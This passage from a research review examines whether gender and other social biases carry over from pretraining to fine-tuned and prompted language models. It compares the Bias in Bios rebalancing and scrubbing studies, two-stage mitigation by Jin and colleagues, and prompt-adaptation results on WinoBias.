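The gender balance of the test set doesn't explain the conflict. Orgad and colleagues tested on equal numbers of women and men, but Orgad and Belinkov found that balancing a test set barely changes the TPR gaps.

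The correlation of 0.94 does not measure the size of the ratios, so it could be high even if rebalancing brought a real improvement. But Steed and colleagues also charted their size at different levels of rebalancing, and it stayed roughly constant.

The correlation that Orgad and colleagues reported ignores size as well, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.32 means that the pattern of gaps changed. A little arithmetic shows that it changed more than in the other study. If the original gaps have a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women, and the new gaps have a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones, then the lowest possible correlation between the new gaps and the share of women is:

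0.76 × 0.94 − √[(1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.94²)] ≈ 0.71 − 0.22 = 0.49

The actual figure was 0.32. The comparison is approximate because one study used differences between rates and the other used ratios, but the choice of statistic probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

The remaining difference is in the text of the biographies. Steed et al. and Baksi et al. removed pronouns, while Orgad et al. kept them when they subsampled. After rebalancing, "she" no longer helps a model predict nursing, so rebalancing has less to correct if the pronouns have already been removed.

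This can't be the full explanation either. In the experiments of Orgad and colleagues, subsampling reduced the TPR gaps more than scrubbing did. If subsampling only stopped the model from relying on pronouns and names, it should not have done better than deleting them. One untested possibility is that a model trained on balanced data benefits from seeing pronouns. It could learn, for example, that a man who mentions surgery may well be a nurse, which is harder if it can't tell that he is a man.

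Steed and colleagues also used a tenth of the learning rate and at most half as many passes through the data, which may have given their models less opportunity to respond to rebalancing. The conflict is therefore unresolved, although scrubbing is the most likely main cause. Subsampling both scrubbed and unscrubbed biographies, with the same model and settings, would test this explanation directly.

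Removing more words may reduce bias when removing pronouns alone does not. Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's vocabulary for words with vectors close to those of "he" and "she", then deleted the 75 closest that were common in the biographies. For the pretrained model, bias fell in every occupation. A second method, which scored words along a gender direction in word2vec, gave similar results. The paper shows the reductions only in charts. The team also seems to have deleted the words from the test biographies, which would make men's and women's texts more alike and narrow the gaps even if the model had learned nothing new.

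The paper's abstract also conflicts with its introduction. According to the abstract, slight changes to the fine-tuning data significantly affect a pretrained model, but the introduction reports such effects only for models that were not pretrained. The experiment with 75 words supports the abstract, while the rebalancing experiment supports the introduction.

### Mitigation in an earlier fine-tuning stage

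Some evidence favours mitigating bias before a model is fine-tuned on its final task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base in two stages. They first trained it on one task while penalising bias, which for gender meant training the encoder so that a classifier would fail to predict gender from its output. They then discarded the classification head and fine-tuned the encoder on the final task with no further mitigation.

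One gender experiment used different halves of Bias in Bios for the two stages. The other used occupation prediction for the first stage and coreference resolution for the second. The table gives the average TPR gap in percentage points for Bias in Bios and the F1 gap on WinoBias for coreference.

| Training | Biographies, TPR gap | Coreference, F1 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 13.83 | 8.04 |
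| Earlier stage without mitigation | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Earlier stage with mitigation | 11.99 | 9.27 |
| Mitigation during the final task | 9.61 | not reported |

The TPR gap on biographies fell by 1.84 points with the mitigated first stage, but the extra training alone accounted for 1.24 of those points. Mitigation accounted for the other 0.60, which is about the same as the variation between runs. Penalising bias during the final task lowered the gap by 4.22 points, so for gender, mitigation in the first stage was a poor substitute.

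Training the encoder on biographies before coreference made the coreference model more biased, raising the F1 gap from 8.04 to 10.54. Mitigating bias during the first stage removed about half of this increase, although the result varied by 1.4 points between runs. An encoder can therefore carry bias from one task into another, even though the second stage updates all its weights.

Mitigation carried over to later fine-tuning most clearly in hate speech detection. On 77,000 test sentences, Jin and colleagues added up how far each group term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total was 21.50 with ordinary fine-tuning, 17.67 when an extra stage without mitigation came first, and 10.02 when that stage included mitigation. They found that the mitigated model gave little weight to words such as "Muslim". At the start of the second stage, small changes to the encoder's weights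 barely affected this, so later fine-tuning had little tendency to bring the bias back.

These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, who describe the two sets of findings as broadly in agreement. Jin and colleagues changed how the encoder responds to a whole task, while SentDebias only subtracts a few directions from its vectors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, goes further and recommends upstream mitigation as effective in general, based on this work. That recommendation is reasonable for hate speech but has little support for gender.

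### Prompted models keep the bias they have

In decoders that developers adapt by prompting, bias carries over strongly. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias sentences. They first had each model continue a text to show whom the pronoun referred to, which they treated as its intrinsic bias. They then put the same question as a multiple-choice prompt, with or without worked examples. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated:

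Selection bias = how often the model chooses the occupation with a male pronoun − how often it does so with a female pronoun

The correlation between selection bias in the two settings was at least 0.94 for every model. It stayed at 0.92 or above even when the prompt asked the model to promote gender equality or embrace misogyny.

The average bias across occupations did fall, from 21.96 to 9.88 percentage points, when the researchers gave Llama 3 70B a prompt without examples. For the 8B model it fell from 36.87 to 27.79. All of that improvement came from sentences whose grammar settles the answer, where the bias dropped from 27.73 to 7.30. In ambiguous sentences, it rose slightly, from 46.01 to 48.69.

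Prompting changes the input but not the weights, so all the associations from earlier training remain, and the prompt contains at most a few dozen examples. Fine-tuning on biographies adjusts the weights to fit hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. These differences help explain why bias survives prompting better than fine-tuning.

The two kinds of study also measured different things. Mackraz and colleagues used the same sentences and formula before and after prompting, so they came close to measuring one behaviour twice. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities in short templates with error rates on biographies, so their correlation of 0.43 would probably have been lower than 0.94 even if stereotypes had transferred fully.

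The prompted models had already been through instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, so their "intrinsic" bias didn't come purely from pretraining. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested versions without instruction tuning, and prompting preserved the bias pattern in these too. For Mistral and Falcon, the intrinsic bias of the original and instruction-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.98, although the bias was somewhat smaller after instruction tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues stress that these are correlations and make no claim about causes.

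Instruction tuning updates the weights, so fixed weights can't be the only reason that bias persists. The content of the training data probably matters more. Instruction data covers many tasks and is unlikely to link occupations with gender as consistently as biographies do, so training on it is less likely to replace the model's existing associations. The toxicity classifier similarly kept its inherited associations when its fine-tuning comments never mentioned the groups concerned.

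Research on other biases in text generators also points to pretraining as the source. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) in models based on OLMo and T5. The experiment swapped the instruction data between the two. The resulting models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same instruction data, and most kept the direction of their original biases.

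Fine-tuning can add biases of its own. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the proportion of biased answers from Olmo-3-7B rose from 17.8% before supervised fine-tuning to 35.8% after. Biases that the study scored as deeper were more likely to match the pretrained model's preferred answer, while shallower ones more often came from fine-tuning.
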